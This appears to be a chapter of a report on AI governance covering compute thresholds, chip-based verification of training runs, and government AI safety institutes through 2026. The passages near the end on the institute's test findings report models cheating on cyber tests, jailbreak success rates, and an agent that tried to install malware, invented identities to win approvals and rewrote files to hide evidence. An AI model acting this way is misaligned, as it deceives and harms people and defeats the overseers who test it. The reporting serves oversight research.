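For each token in its training data, a model performs about six operations per parameter. Making the prediction takes two of them, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens therefore needs a total of about

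C ≈ 6 × N × D

For the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the published figure. A model with one trillion parameters would pass 10²⁶ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Nvidia's H100, a specialised AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would need almost four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real runs take longer because chips do not always work at full speed.

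Compute appeals to regulators partly because a developer can estimate it before a training run starts. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that the number is simple and objective, and that a company that can afford a very large run can probably afford to comply with the rules. In 2023 the compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost roughly $100 million or more, so a threshold at that level leaves out universities and small companies. Toner and Fist also thought that, if AI development continued along the same lines, new abilities would probably appear first in models that took enormous amounts of compute.

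People can still disagree about what to count. The formula covers only the main run, but under Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, the total also includes fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data (training material produced by other models). For example, a company might use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main run, 1.5 × 10²⁴ to have an older model write extra training text, and 10²⁴ to fine-tune the result. The total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although no single step exceeds it.

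### Compute governance before 2023

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. The same year, Tim Hwang argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers studying AI's effects on society had paid too little attention to hardware. Both works gave reasons to track compute, but neither proposed a legal limit on training runs.

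Brundage, Avin and their co-authors came closer to a compute threshold in their 2020 report on how outsiders could check AI developers' claims. They recommended that at least one AI laboratory measure precisely how much compute a single project used, and that work be done on secure hardware for machine learning. A regulator enforcing a threshold would need both, although they presented these measures mainly as ways for companies to earn trust.

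By 2022 there was also better data. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, by Jaime Sevilla and others, collected estimates for more than a hundred systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since around 2010. The difference from the 2018 estimate of three and a half months matters a great deal when choosing a threshold, because the largest runs would grow sixteenfold in two years at the slower rate and more than a hundredfold at the faster one.

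In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of high-performance chips to China, partly out of concern that China might use them to develop weapons or abuse human rights. These controls, like the American limits on computer exports in the 1990s, applied to hardware, not training runs. A Chinese company that already had enough chips could legally train a model of any size, while the controls could stop a Chinese laboratory from buying the same chips for climate research.

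### Verifying a limit on training

In March 2023, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way to check what chips had been used for. Shavit hoped such checks might one day let the United States and China agree on permitted uses of the chips and relax the export controls. The paper compared the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb.

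The scheme relies on *hashes*. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can calculate the code again, but it is practically impossible to find a different file with the same code. The scheme would work like this:

1. Governments monitor the factories that make advanced chips, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023. Each chip has an identification number, and a directory records who owns it.
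2. Software built into the chip interrupts it at random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average, and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and the weights at various stages.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random. They check each chip's number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. A developer that does not want inspectors in its data centre can send the chips to a neutral site.
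5. The developer identifies the training record that produced the copied weights. On computers that both sides trust, cut off from any outside network, a program repeats a few short stretches of the training and compares the results with the record.
6. If the record is genuine, another program checks whether the run broke a rule. The rule could limit total compute, but it could also concern the training data or the finished model's test scores.

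The inspectors never see the data or the weights themselves, which should make companies more willing to take part. The snapshots have to come at random moments, because otherwise a developer could swap in harmless weights just before each one. To prevent a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones, each run would have to start from random weights that inspectors could reproduce.

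Inspectors could probably detect a violation by examining a small sample of a company's chips. Suppose the limit is 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what Google used to train PaLM, and a company with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model using twice that much compute. Only snapshots from the second half of the run would be incriminating, because the first half is within the limit. If the second half takes 30 days, it occupies about 990 chips, or 1 percent of the company's stock. Each of these chips has about a 95 percent chance of taking at least one snapshot in that time. A randomly chosen chip from the company's stock therefore has about a 0.94 percent chance of holding an incriminating snapshot, and inspectors who examined about 245 chips a month would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one such chip.

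Larger training runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, even if there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is fewer than the roughly 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes that one inspector can check a thousand chips a year and that the directory of chips is complete.

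The biggest unsolved problem is checking the training records. Shavit adapted the idea from earlier research on proving who had trained a model, but other researchers had already found ways to fool those checks. A government trying to hide a training run would also have more money than an ordinary cheat and would know the true record it was trying to disguise. Shavit therefore presented the scheme as a list of technical problems to solve, not as something a government could adopt at once.

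The scheme would also miss some chips and models. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Inspectors have no simple way to tell training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The scheme would not cover small models or stolen copies of large ones. Shavit accepted this because enforcing rules on everyone's personal computers would require unacceptable surveillance.

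The scheme gave inspectors physical objects to count, specialised chips, which earlier proposals such as Chesterman's had not. Counting them was possible only because the leading models had come to need so many.

### Where the numbers came from

Shavit also contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP four months later. An appendix gives the figure only as an example of a simple approach, which would treat any foundation model above the threshold as potentially dangerous. Initially exempting all models below it would spare small and academic developers. The appendix argues that models with more compute tend to be more capable, but does not explain why the danger should begin at 10²⁶ FLOP rather than, say, 3 × 10²⁵.

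In October 2023 President Biden's executive order used the same number. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, presumably because such models were much smaller. Both thresholds were temporary, and the order (Federal Register, 2023) gives no reason for either. It counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a company could not avoid the requirements by switching to integer arithmetic.

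The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report their location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, at which a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about twelve days. The order also called for rules requiring American cloud companies to tell the government when foreign customers trained large models on their computers. If a developer did not report a run, officials might still learn of it from the company that owned the machines.

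The best explanation of the 10²⁶ threshold came from Scott Wiener, a California state senator who used it in a 2024 bill. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press report, quotes Wiener as writing that the number excluded existing models that people had tested and found unable to cause critical harm. On this reasoning, the threshold marks the limit of what people had tested, and setting it doesn't require knowing how dangerous a model above it will be. This is a sensible place to start paying attention, though the limit moves whenever somebody tests a larger model.

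The EU chose 10²⁵ for a different purpose, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes as capturing models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. The Commission estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He thought few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many companies, probably including the French company Mistral, had spent more than $10 million.

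The European Commission explains more clearly how it derived a smaller threshold, 10²³ FLOP. Under its guidelines, training compute above this level is one sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the formula above, that dataset would contain about 17 trillion tokens. The preamble to the AI Act gave the Commission a reason to choose one billion parameters, because it treats models of at least that size, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose.

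### From the executive order to state laws

The executive order set the first compute threshold in force, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Before the order was revoked in January 2025, Wiener had already used the same number in a California bill, Senate Bill 1047. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. A company that found a much more efficient training method would therefore still have had to comply.

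After complaints that the bill would hold back innovation, lawmakers replaced the performance test with a cost test. The bill then covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations* points out that this reversed the effect of the second test. The performance test could bring in a capable model trained with little compute, while the cost test could exempt a model trained with a great deal of compute if chips had become cheap. The governor vetoed the bill.

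California's Senate Bill 53, passed the following year, kept the 10²⁶ threshold but replaced the model's cost with the developer's revenue. Maldonado describes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* how other states followed it. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost test and covered distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones). Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. Illinois and a bipartisan draft of a federal law use the same definition.

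| Rule | Training compute above | Money test | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023; revoked 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | None | The Department of Commerce sets new conditions |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | None | The Commission can amend it |
| California SB 1047, final version, 2024; vetoed | 10²⁶ | Training costs over $100 million | A state agency sets it from 2027 |
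| California SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Strictest rules only for developers with revenue of $500 million or more | The state reassesses it every year |
| New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | As in California | – |

Revenue is easier to check than the cost of a training run, since companies already keep accounts. But it measures past sales, and a dangerous model could come from a company that has not sold anything. Suppose a new company raises $2 billion from investors and spends $200 million on its first model. It could pass 10²⁶ operations and still avoid the strictest rules, which would apply to an established company training a similar model.

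The EU has no revenue test, but a developer above its threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Its duties then go well beyond filing a report, because it has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

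In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced models. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it encourages companies to give the government access to their leading models for 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline, and explicitly prohibits any licensing requirement. Companies can decline to give access, whereas Biden's order required them to report above a set amount of compute.

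### Is compute a good sign of danger?

Regulators care about training compute only as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and about capabilities only as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations* warns that a definition based on two proxies can easily stop serving its purpose. It cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If rules apply above 10²⁶ FLOP, developers have a reason to look for methods that improve a model without raising its FLOP count.

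The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a broader case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As KSL reports, she argued that using such numbers as a proxy for risk had "no clear scientific support", and that the existing thresholds would probably fail to reduce that risk. Hooker had also contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, though that paper notes that its authors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

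Her objection fits the evidence about unpredictable capabilities. A model's danger usually depends on how well it performs particular tasks, and compute predicts this much less well than it predicts average loss. Shavit acknowledged the same problem and left it to future research to find a principled way to choose a threshold.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend thresholds as a first filter. A model that crosses the threshold receives further scrutiny, such as evaluations, whose results determine which safeguards it needs. They consider compute a better first filter than other proposed measures because regulators can learn early how much a model uses and outsiders can verify the amount.

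The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10²⁶ FLOP. If crossing the threshold only means reporting and testing the model, its developer can still train it. This is a good reply to people who worry about restricting harmless models, but it works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which may get no tests at all. Since harmless models above the threshold only have to undergo some tests, it should be set low enough to catch some of them. This favours the EU's approach, which sets a lower threshold and allows models below it to be added.

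Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, acknowledged that compute thresholds did not capture exactly what their supporters wanted, but he thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing. His point is fair, but it does not help a regulator choose between compute and a better measure.

Toner and Fist discussed several other criteria in 2023, including scores on benchmarks, the energy used in training and the number of people who use the model. Compute does not measure how widely a model is used. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told the Associated Press that some models would affect society far more than others and should meet a higher standard. A small model that millions of people use for medical advice may do more harm than a huge one that is never released. However, nobody knows before a model's release how many users it will have, and a stolen model can be dangerous with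 only one user.

### More efficient training

A fixed threshold also becomes a poorer measure of capability as training methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year for the same result. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2024, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2025 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2026. By then, an equally capable model would be well below both California's threshold and the EU's.

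Developers keep using more compute to train their best models. No model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed his order, and according to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. She cites a projection by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have crossed this threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although the rule was intended for only a handful.

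These trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator who wants to cover every model above a certain level of danger has to lower it as training becomes more efficient, while one who wants to watch only the leading models has to raise it as they grow. The right change therefore depends on whether "frontier" means dangerous or merely advanced. The EU's documents leave some room for both meanings. *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the threshold in response to better algorithms and hardware, while the European Commission wants it to keep singling out the most advanced models.

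*Frontier AI Regulation* had anticipated the first problem. It suggested that a threshold could fall automatically under a formula based on new models' scores on standard tests, much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. The appendix also noted that the level of ability that counts as dangerous could rise if society gets better at defending itself. For example, if companies repaired most of the flaws that a model could exploit, it might be reasonable to relax the rules for models with the same hacking skills.

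An international ban needs a lower threshold than a reporting rule because it is meant to prevent dangerous models from being trained at all. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worries about superintelligence, proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those between 10²² and 10²⁴. These thresholds would have required inspectors to monitor the training of GPT-3 and would have made training PaLM illegal. MIRI chose low numbers because nobody knows how much compute dangerous AI requires, and because methods would keep improving while states negotiated. These are good reasons for caution if one accepts the need for a ban, but they also show how much the choice depends on judgement. California's threshold is a hundred times higher, and researchers do not yet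 know which of the two is closer to the level at which models become dangerous.

### Ability that does not come from the main run

Thresholds count compute used in training, but a model also uses compute every time it answers a question. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about a hundred times as much. The extra compute may improve the answer, but it does not count towards the threshold.

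Distillation is another gap. Suppose a company uses a model with one trillion parameters, trained with well over 10²⁶ FLOP, to write two trillion tokens of text, then trains a new model with 10 billion parameters on that text. By the usual formula, training the small model takes only 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the EU's method, the company also has to count the compute it used to write the text, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the total is still less than half of the EU's threshold. The small model will probably not be as good as the large one, but it may inherit much of the large model's ability. The original RAISE Act would have covered some models like this one, and New York lost that useful coverage when it adopted California's wording.

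Developers might also try to divide their training into pieces. Toner and Fist compare this to American banking, where institutions have to report transactions above $10,000 and some customers split their payments. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes a version that needs no dishonesty, in which one company could publish the weights of a model trained just below the threshold and another could download it and continue the training until the total was above. The paper suggests some minimal rules on publishing the weights of models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold. The final version of SB 1047 would have covered the second company if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing more than $10 million, to fine-tune a model already above the main threshold.

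In at least one case, a leading developer probably used less training compute for a better model. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025), concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have found it more cost-effective to put additional work into the later stages of training a smaller model. This is an outside estimate, since OpenAI has not published either figure, and Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again. But a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would probably have placed GPT-4.5, the weaker model, above GPT-5.

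### Regulating the developer

Applying the rules to companies instead of individual models avoids some of these problems. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), for example by covering developers that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development. The company would have to manage the risks of everything it builds, including distilled models and models it uses only internally. This duty would apply whether a model's ability came from the main training run, later training or extra computation when the model is used.

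The revenue tests in the state laws already do this in part, but the laws still apply only to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A test based only on spending would cover the new company with $2 billion from investors. It might also cover a carmaker that spends heavily on driving software and has no interest in general-purpose models, so the law would still need to describe the kind of AI it covers. Like most compute thresholds, a spending test would miss a small team that fine-tunes someone else's published model for a dangerous purpose.

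Spending is a less convenient measure than compute for an international agreement. A government can read the accounts of its own companies, but a rival state could hide its spending in a military budget or divide it among several firms. Advanced chips have to come from a few factories and go into large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so foreign inspectors are more likely to find them. An international body might therefore have to keep looking for large training runs even if national regulators gave up compute thresholds and regulated the companies directly.

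## Government safety institutes and in-house technical capacity

An inspector who finds a large training run still needs someone who can work out what the finished model can do. Most international designs before 2023 gave an agency power to inspect, set standards or advise, but seldom described who would examine AI systems or how they would be hired. Wilson's treaty had a standing body of experts and Chesterman's agency had its own staff, but neither proposal explained how these people would examine a model.

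The idea that governments need in-house technical experts predates 2023, as does some of the practice. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that they worked significantly better for some groups of people than for others. NIST later housed the American AI safety institute.

### Two proposals from 2021

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, cited NIST's tests and argued that governments should do this kind of work continuously, as they do when measuring inflation. Governments instead learned about AI by consulting experts occasionally, which was too slow. Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to test products for bias and other faults, and to track which areas of research were advancing. They also suggested monitoring who was using large amounts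 of compute, as an early warning of highly capable systems such as language models.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to keep the core of AI measurement in-house, even if universities or companies did parts of it. Officials who did the measuring would understand what policymakers needed and could advise other departments. Whittlestone and Clark worried that a government might set up a measurement body with no connection to the people making decisions, so they suggested starting with small projects that met a clear need.

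This was very different from the later institutes. According to a footnote, officials would test what was commercially available and would not seek more information than an ordinary customer could get. They would therefore have encountered a dangerous model no earlier than the public did.

*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) came closer to an international design. It described four jobs that a European AI agency, which the European Parliament had called for in 2017 and 2019, might do: coordinate existing efforts, analyse developments, draft policy, and investigate whether companies and governments follow the rules. Stix argued that institutions like this would benefit from their own computing power and testing facilities. Without them, companies could become the only source of information about what is technically possible, and could use that position to shape the rules. Outside experts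 can help, but staff have to know enough to ask them the right questions.

Stix also pointed out that the founding members of an international body usually expect a share of the jobs. If an agency had 40 technical posts and each of its 27 member states expected at least one, at most 13 would be left for the best candidates regardless of nationality. Her solution was to add outside networks or panels of experts.

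The earlier international proposals therefore did leave a gap, but other writing on AI governance had already begun to fill it. The main thing the institutes of 2023 added was having officials examine unreleased models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, which neither paper had proposed.

The idea may have reached the British government fairly directly. In their paper, Whittlestone and Clark thanked Matt Clifford, who later helped organise the Bletchley summit, and Lewis Ho, who worked on both detailed international designs of 2023. This shows only that Clifford and Ho had discussed the paper or commented on a draft.

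### From building models to testing them

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Large language models had prompted the spending, and the government initially wanted to build them. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described the taskforce's job as accelerating the country's capability in foundation models, and gave ChatGPT as an example of such a model. According to The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023), the taskforce would develop these models for public services and the wider economy, to make the country more competitive and less dependent on others.

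By June, when the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair, the taskforce's mission included safety research. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* compared the taskforce to the pandemic Vaccine Taskforce, which had authority to make decisions quickly. The change also made financial sense, because £100 million would have paid for roughly one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 2023 prices but could pay a team of testers for years.

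In September 2023 the UK government renamed its AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and on 2 November, as the Bletchley summit ended, turned it into the permanent AI Safety Institute. By then the taskforce had spent four months building its team. According to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control.

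The institute is part of the science and technology department and is not a regulator. It can tell a developer or a minister that a model is dangerous but cannot stop the model's release. Its staff earn less than they would in the private sector, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has recruited very good technical people (*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, claimed it was the largest government team in the world working on AI capabilities and risks.

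The institute's current budget is less clear. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced another £500 million in November 2026 for a package that included testing frontier AI. The money must also pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute may get only a small part of it.

The United States announced its institute at about the same time as Britain. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, several governments agreed to form an international network of these institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten countries besides the UK, including France and Japan. The British institute's free testing software, Inspect, has probably done as much as diplomacy to connect them, because several other institutes use it and can run one another's tests.

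### The changes of 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. It also stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December the international network dropped "safety" from its name too.

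Kyle insisted that the British institute's work would not change. That was partly true, since weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control had been on its list since 2023. But bias had also been on the list until a minister removed it in a press release. At the Munich Security Conference, Kyle argued that scientists should not decide what counts as discrimination. That is a reasonable objection to scientists making the rules, but a weaker objection to their measuring bias. NIST's staff did not have to decide what is fair before finding that a system recognised some people's faces less reliably than others'.

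Stix had warned that institutions are hard to change once they exist. The British case suggests that they can also be too easy to change. Within two years, ministers redirected the same organisation from building models to testing them, and then narrowed the tests. The first change was probably an improvement, but an institute without a legal mandate has little protection against bad changes.

### Access to unreleased models

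Companies give the British institute access to their models under voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 this arrangement partly broke down. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

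Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model because the companies were American.

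The UK regained access 17 days after Politico's report. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In October he announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he also thought a country relying on other people's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

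A tester who loses access for seventeen days can miss the only chance to examine a model before its release, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. The testers Whittlestone and Clark imagined would have avoided the dispute by using models as ordinary customers. But they could have tested models only after release, and they could not have tested a model like Mythos 5.1 this way, because Anthropic offered it only to approved partners.

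A government could instead make disclosure compulsory. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes requiring developers to report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their hardware stocks, and legally protecting employees who report problems. Otherwise, a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing about it. This is a stronger version of the 2021 monitoring idea, but each government would apply it to developers in its own country, so it would help the US government much more than the British one.

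### What the tests have found

In April 2026 the British institute reported that a model had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. With samples this small, chance alone would put the newer version at least this far ahead about 18 percent of the time if the two were equally good.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and errors were independent, the two results would correspond to success rates of about 96.3 and 98.4 percent per step. A small improvement in reliability on each step can therefore double the number of complete attacks, as Schaeffer and colleagues' work on all-or-nothing scores would suggest.

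Another result is more useful for deciding how quickly governments need to act. According to the AI Security Institute, recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, perform about as well at cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a closed model can now carry out a serious attack, defenders may have less than half a year before criminals can run something similar on their own computers, where no company can monitor how it is used.

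The institute has also tested safeguards. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful responses. Every model failed at least some of the time. About 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded, but if each attempt independently had that chance, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

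Test scores can also overstate a model's skill because models sometimes cheat. Five leading models broke the rules of the institute's cyber tests in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

It is hard to tell how much of this was new to the developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, which would be the clearest example of outsiders finding what companies had missed. Their source is the annual report of the department that runs the institute, so it isn't independent evidence. Companies can also run simulated attacks and try to break their own safeguards. But they usually can't test a rival's unreleased model, so an institute with access to several companies' models can better compare them.

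In August the institute reported an accidental discovery. During a cyber test, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people outside the task. The institute had given them internet access to make the test realistic. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes what seems to be the same test, in which Anthropic's Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped it after about an hour. The institute said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

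This information was valuable, but the institute got it by exposing the public to the danger it was supposed to study. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test the month before, so government testers were no better protected than companies against this kind of mistake. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), described tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests and a review of test design. It resumed most testing around the start of October.

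The institute's advice has reached the top of the British government, so Whittlestone and Clark's worry about a measurement body that nobody listens to has not come true there. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and divides her time between the two jobs. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, it also warned that companies' use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and called for an international agreement.

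### An institute, a regulator and an inspectorate

Stix distinguished between an investigator that relies on the goodwill of the organisation it examines and one with a legal right to documents and data. The British institute relies on goodwill. The European Commission's AI Office gained the legal right in August 2026, and the international inspectorate in the table does not exist.

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | International inspectorate |
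|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Legal right to documents and to evaluate models | Whatever its members agree |
| After a bad result | Tells the developer and ministers | Can order changes, restrict sales or impose a fine | Would probably report to members |
| Technical staff | An experienced team on public-sector pay | 36 people in the evaluation unit when its powers began | Would have to recruit across many countries |
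| Depends most on | Companies and the US government | Willingness to use its powers | The United States and China |

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can demand technical documents, evaluate general-purpose models itself, order corrections and impose fines. It can also evaluate a model before release, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A new developer with no sales could therefore be fined €15 million, although California's strictest rules would not apply to it.

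The office seems to have too few staff for its powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began. If 30 models a year needed a thorough evaluation, and each took four people three months, the work would occupy 30 full-time staff, leaving six to retest older models and investigate incidents. The office can also draw on a scientific adviser from Oxford and a panel of 60 outside experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Stix would have approved of the panel only if the office's own staff knew what to ask it.

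The office used its new powers within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In some requests, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Lawyers can do much of this work, so it doesn't yet show whether 36 people are enough to test the models.

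Political pressure may matter as much as staff numbers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when it announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a law other than the AI Act. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wanted the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

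Britain could combine the two models by giving its institute legal powers. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI, and *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece on LabourList, argued that the institute was well placed to become the regulator. The government had not introduced a bill by then, and in November 2026 the institute still could not compel a company to share a model. A reasonable argument for caution is that an engineer may discuss a half-understood problem more freely with a visiting scientist than with an official who can fine the company. The government could reduce this risk by giving the institute a right of access and leaving penalties to another body, an option Stix had raised for investigators.

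An international inspectorate would need legal access and skilled staff, and would have to divide its posts among its members. The events of September 2026 make access look less likely. If the United States will not let a close ally test American models until its own agencies have finished, it is unlikely to admit inspectors who answer to many governments, including rivals. The certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues would partly avoid this problem because it leaves oversight of companies to national regulators.

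### Countries without an institute

Most countries have no such institute. If Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of eleven is right, more than 180 members of the United Nations lack one of their own, though the EU's office serves 27 states. Kenya was the only African country among the first members of the international network, and China was not a member. A country outside the network has to trust tests that others designed, which may leave out what matters most to it, such as whether a model's safeguards work in its main languages.

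The institutes do not yet agree on methods. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes. A company would prefer one test to two, but some variety is useful while the science is young, because a second team may notice what the first missed. Agreeing on how to report results would be more helpful than agreeing on a single test, because a government without its own testers could then at least compare the results.

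Burnham has offered to open the British institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. The offer could help countries that cannot afford a team of their own, and sharing expertise is much easier to arrange than a new agency. But Britain can lend only its staff and methods. To let another country see an unreleased American model, it would need the company's permission and probably the US government's as well.

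## AI companies as parties to international arrangements

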